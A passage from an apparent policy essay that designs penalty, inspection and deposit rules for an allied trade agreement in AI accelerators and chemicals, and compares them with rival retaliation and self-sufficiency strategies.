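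Setting the penalty above the minimum needed to deter diversion leaves room for the escape price. Suppose a joint inspection confirms 90% of real diversions and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. The customs alarm and the inspection then agree after 54% of diversions and in 0.1% of honest quarters. If the response arrives two quarters after the diversion, the minimum penalty is 100/(0.95² × 0.539), or about $206 million. If the cap is 50% higher, at about $310 million, hiding a diversion costs A about $150 million on average, which is more than an escape price of $120 million. The higher cap would also deter diversion if the estimate of A's gain were a third too low.

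Nobody has measured how well such inspections work. If they were no better than the customs count, the cap would have to rise to about $465 million. A's gain is also hard to observe. WTO arbitrators faced a similar problem with prohibited subsidies and used the value of the subsidy. In a shortage, the difference between the contract price and the market price at home would give a rough estimate of A's gain.

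The harm to B can also exceed A's gain. If the missing item were a lithography part with only one maker, A might gain $100 million while B lost $400 million. The equivalence standard would then permit a larger response than is needed for deterrence. But a payment large enough to compensate B for an openly declared emergency would again tempt A to hide one. For such parts, the partners would do better to verify the emergency before A withholds anything.

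### The missing 20,000, day by day

The timetable starts when the quarter ends and B's customs officers have counted 80,000 accelerators.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 | B sends A its count and shipping records, in private, and goes on supplying chemicals |
| 20 | A's explanation is due, and B counts again to catch late ships |
| 20–55 | Joint inspectors compare what A's plants produced with what each customer received |
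| 60 | The inspectors report |
| 65 | After a finding of diversion, B freezes A's deposit and suspends fast customs treatment |
| 90 | If the chips are still missing, the bank pays B from the deposit, up to the cap |
| 180 | All measures end, unless a new finding renews them |

Many cases should end by day 20. If the missing crates were on a ship that docked two days after the quarter closed, the second count will include them, and nobody outside the ministries needs to hear about it.

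Suppose instead that B's chips have not arrived, and that A's plants normally make 500,000 accelerators a quarter, a fifth of them for B. If inspectors find that output fell to 400,000 and every customer lost 20%, there was an accident, and A owes B the chips later. If output held at 500,000, someone in A diverted B's chips, and the inspectors have to establish whether the government directed it or a company sold to a higher bidder. If output fell to 480,000 and B's deliveries fell by the full 20,000, A had a real shortfall but passed all of it to B. The partners would have to decide beforehand how to treat that case. The GATT's principle of an equitable share would make A answerable for about 16,000 of the 20,000 missing chips.

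If deliberate breaches occur in 2% of quarters, a single customs alarm indicates a 20% chance of a breach. With the assumed inspection rates, that rises to about 92% if an inspection confirms the alarm. If the inspection ends without an answer, for instance because a company refuses to open its books, B takes no action, but the shortfall stays on a running account that the partners keep for the whole agreement. If A's government blocks a second inspection within a year, the burden of proof moves to A.

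If A had declared an emergency before the quarter closed, it would owe $120 million and the missing chips, and no inspector would need to visit.

### Four rival rules

Under **strict reciprocity**, B would hold back a fifth of its chemicals for as long as A holds back a fifth of its accelerators. Voters and judges can understand this rule, and it requires no estimate of detection rates or of A's profits. It also limits retaliation, because neither side may do more than the other did. It works well when both sides can see every breach. Otherwise, if one late ship is mistaken for a breach, the two sides take turns punishing each other, and a response equal to the harm leaves concealed diversion profitable because it is sometimes missed.

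**Heavy deterrent punishment.** A penalty that never has to be imposed does no harm, so a partner might as well threaten a frightening one. This argument is strongest for goods whose loss would be catastrophic and for breaches that are hard to detect, where L becomes very large. Theory partly supports it, since Abreu and colleagues proved that extreme responses to strong evidence can do as well as graded ones. But a $1 billion penalty after every single alarm would cost an honest supplier about $48 million a quarter on average, compared with less than $1 million if the penalty followed only confirmed alarms. These figures are a much stronger argument against heavy punishment on weak evidence than against heavy punishment in general. Another reason for moderation is that a government may not dare to impose a huge penalty on an ally, and the ally will know that.

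**No retaliation.** Advocates of restraint can point out that most WTO disputes ended before anyone retaliated, and that bargaining got diodes flowing to carmakers again. Nvidia and its peers also want foreign customers, and the Elcano Royal Institute expects large technology firms to resist losing markets, which it thinks lowers the risk of new American restrictions. At the highest benefit-to-cost ratio in the Harvard experiments, always cooperating would have earned only about 5% less than the best strategy in use. But some of the other players in those experiments did punish, and at the lowest ratio, always cooperating would have lost money.

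The table compares these rules with the nine clauses for a hidden diversion that gains A $100 million. The first two rows assume a response one quarter after a single alarm.

| Rule | Loss imposed on A | A's average result from a hidden diversion | Average loss per quarter to an honest A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocity | $60 million | +$69 million | $2.9 million |
| Heavy punishment | $1 billion | −$423 million | $48 million |
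| No retaliation | None | +$100 million | None |
| Nine clauses | $310 million | −$51 million | $0.3 million |

Reducing dependence on the partner is the strongest rival to a response rule, because a reserve or a second supplier helps whether a shortfall was an accident, a misunderstanding or a betrayal. The buyer doesn't need inspectors or a judge to benefit from either, and a country that needs its partner less has less reason to punish it.

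Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues for "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would keep control of the layers of AI that matter most to them and accept dependence in the others. They would jointly stockpile accelerators, write software that can move between suppliers, and keep open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as a fallback. None of this would close the gap with the United States. Brookings says a credible effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding sources can now provide tens of billions. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, would run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

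Leicht is more sceptical of building at home. Leicht argues that no middle power can catch up at the frontier, and that a national champion that nearly catches up may be worse than none, because ministers will keep waiting for it. Leicht recommends that countries import the best systems and insure separately against three risks.

- Suppliers may raise prices or degrade the service. The remedy is to avoid being locked in to one vendor.
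- They may ration supply when computing capacity is short. Buying from providers in several countries helps, but nobody can stockpile AI capability, and a supplier can always plead constraints that lie outside the contract.
- They may cut a country off. Some secure domestic data centres and a second-best developer in an allied country would keep essential services going.

The second risk is another form of misread defection, because a buyer cannot tell whether a supplier's constraint is real or feigned. Diversification reduces the harm but doesn't help the buyer tell which it is, so a buyer would still want the inspections in clause 2.

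Diodes cost a few cents each, so they are much cheaper to stockpile than accelerators. A few months' supply of diodes would have kept Honda's plants open. If an accelerator costs $30,000 and loses a quarter of its value each year, a reserve of 20,000 loses $150 million in value a year. In the example, losing a quarter's supply harms B by $60 million, so an idle reserve would be worth holding only if shortfalls were frequent or far more damaging. B could instead rent out the reserve on contracts that let it reclaim the machines at short notice, at some loss to the tenants.

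Less dependence also changes the incentives on both sides. In the earlier payoff table, both partners get 1 when trade stops. If B builds alternatives that raise its payoff during a stoppage to 2, a stoppage lowers its payoff by 1 a quarter instead of 2. B can then respond more credibly to a breach by A, but A needs a stoppage more than twice as long to deter B. Full self-sufficiency would remove the deterrent on B, along with most of the reason for the agreement. Mutual dependence provides some security, and Brookings sees it as "a reason for restraint on all sides".

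Brookings and Leicht disagree about how openly to use that dependence. Leicht wants middle powers to negotiate together and aggressively exploit bottlenecks such as Dutch lithography and Korean memory. Brookings warns that using these bottlenecks to apply pressure would invite the confrontation its strategy aims to avoid. A written rule is a middle course because it states in advance what a partner would withhold, how much and for how long. Washington may object even to such a rule. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, describes Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Nobody has established whether the department sent it.

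The American alternative is to make partners more comfortable with dependence. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests offering them data centres in their own countries and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. These measures address fears about spying and jurisdiction but do little for a buyer whose next shipment fails to arrive.

### Small breaches, repeated

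A supplier that knows the rule can exploit it. If B raises the alarm only below 90,000 accelerators, A can ship 95,000 every quarter and withhold 20,000 a year. A can also breach every other quarter and rely on B's patience. The lenient strategies at Harvard had the same weakness.

The running account deals with most of this. B adds up deliveries since the agreement began and compares the total with what A promised. Late shipments eventually arrive, so an honest supplier's balance returns towards zero, but diverted chips never arrive, so the deficit grows. If a deficit of 20,000 chips triggers notice, a supplier shipping 95,000 a quarter reaches it after a year. A supplier that breaches every other quarter reaches it with its first breach, and its deficit doubles with the second.

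A could still run up a deficit of 19,000 and never clear it, so the partners would settle the account each year. Lost production also accumulates and looks like diversion, so the account leads only to an inspection. Small breaches would then bring only a small, brief gain. Eliminating them would require a trigger so sensitive that honest suppliers would constantly set it off, and the governments Park describes also tolerate a little cheating to avoid that.

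### A supplier too strong to punish

The United States designs most of the accelerators and runs most of the frontier models, so it may absorb a capped response. The Elcano Royal Institute describes Washington as the arbiter of access, with allies ranked ahead of mere clients in a disruption. The EU has prepared duties on €93 billion of American goods but has not collected them.

Suppose B can impose a loss of at most $100 million, because A can buy its chemicals elsewhere. Under the nine clauses, a hidden diversion would then gain A $100 million and cost it about $49 million on average. The $310 million cap would be irrelevant because B could not impose a loss that large.

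Buyers could respond together. If three buyers could each impose $100 million in costs, the expected cost would rise to about $146 million. Park mentions a 1999 model by Giovanni Maggi in which an institution makes joint responses possible by sharing information about violations, but concedes that third countries rarely retaliate in practice. A deposit is more promising, because A pays it while it still wants the agreement and B needs no leverage later.

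A dominant supplier might sign such an agreement for commercial reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation wants the United States to become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative, and Leicht warns that buyers without a tolerable offer may pursue AI sovereignty instead. A guarantee backed by money would be a selling point. The joint inspections would also protect an honest American supplier from false accusations by its customers.

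None of this would restrain a supplier that had stopped valuing the agreement. In Park's model, governments obey the judge because they would otherwise return to a worse world of private suspicion and tariff wars. If that world would do the stronger partner little harm, the objection succeeds, and the weaker partner can protect itself only by reducing its dependence.

### The cost of waiting

Sixty days is a long time in a chip shortage. New accelerators take months to make, and a laboratory that loses a quarter's supply may fall behind its competitors.

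Retaliation would not produce the chips any faster, though. In the example, two months of missing accelerators cost B about $40 million. After one alarm, the chance that A is cheating is 20%, so waiting for the inspectors costs B at most $8 million on average, even if an immediate response would have restored supply overnight. An immediate $191 million response would fall on an honest partner four times out of five, which averages $153 million in undeserved punishment per alarm. Waiting is better unless the harm is about 19 times larger or the first alarm is much more reliable.

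Some goods do involve harm that large, and for those the deadlines should be shorter. For AI models, which users cannot stockpile, the partners could allow one day for notice and two weeks for testing, which is roughly how long the review of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took before access began to return. Hospitals, utilities and cyber defenders that the partners have agreed on would keep their access meanwhile. For accelerators, A could lend B chips from its own reserve while the inspectors work, then take them back or bill B for them, depending on what the inspectors find.

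### Elections, parliaments and angry companies

Ministers do not always keep to schedules. A government that faces an election may retaliate on day 6, or refuse to end its measures on day 180 because ending them would look weak. Companies that lost chips will complain publicly long before day 60. This objection is hard to answer with evidence, because neither the experiments nor the models include electoral pressure.

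An agreement should make both the start and the end of a response automatic, and parliaments should approve both when they ratify the agreement. Ministers find it easier to let a measure lapse than to vote to end it, and easier to blame a panel for starting one than to start it themselves. The EU's metal duties are a cautionary example, because they now start only if the Commission acts.

Private notice also gives officials time to resolve a shortfall, and one resolved by day 20 need not become a question of national pride. But if a parliament later learns that a shortfall was hidden, it will trust the next explanation less.

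Legislatures can still override what the partners agreed. The MATCH Act would impose one legislature's schedule on allies who never agreed to it, and no clause could prevent that. A clear rule would at least make any departure public and unmistakable, which gives the other partners better evidence than they usually have.
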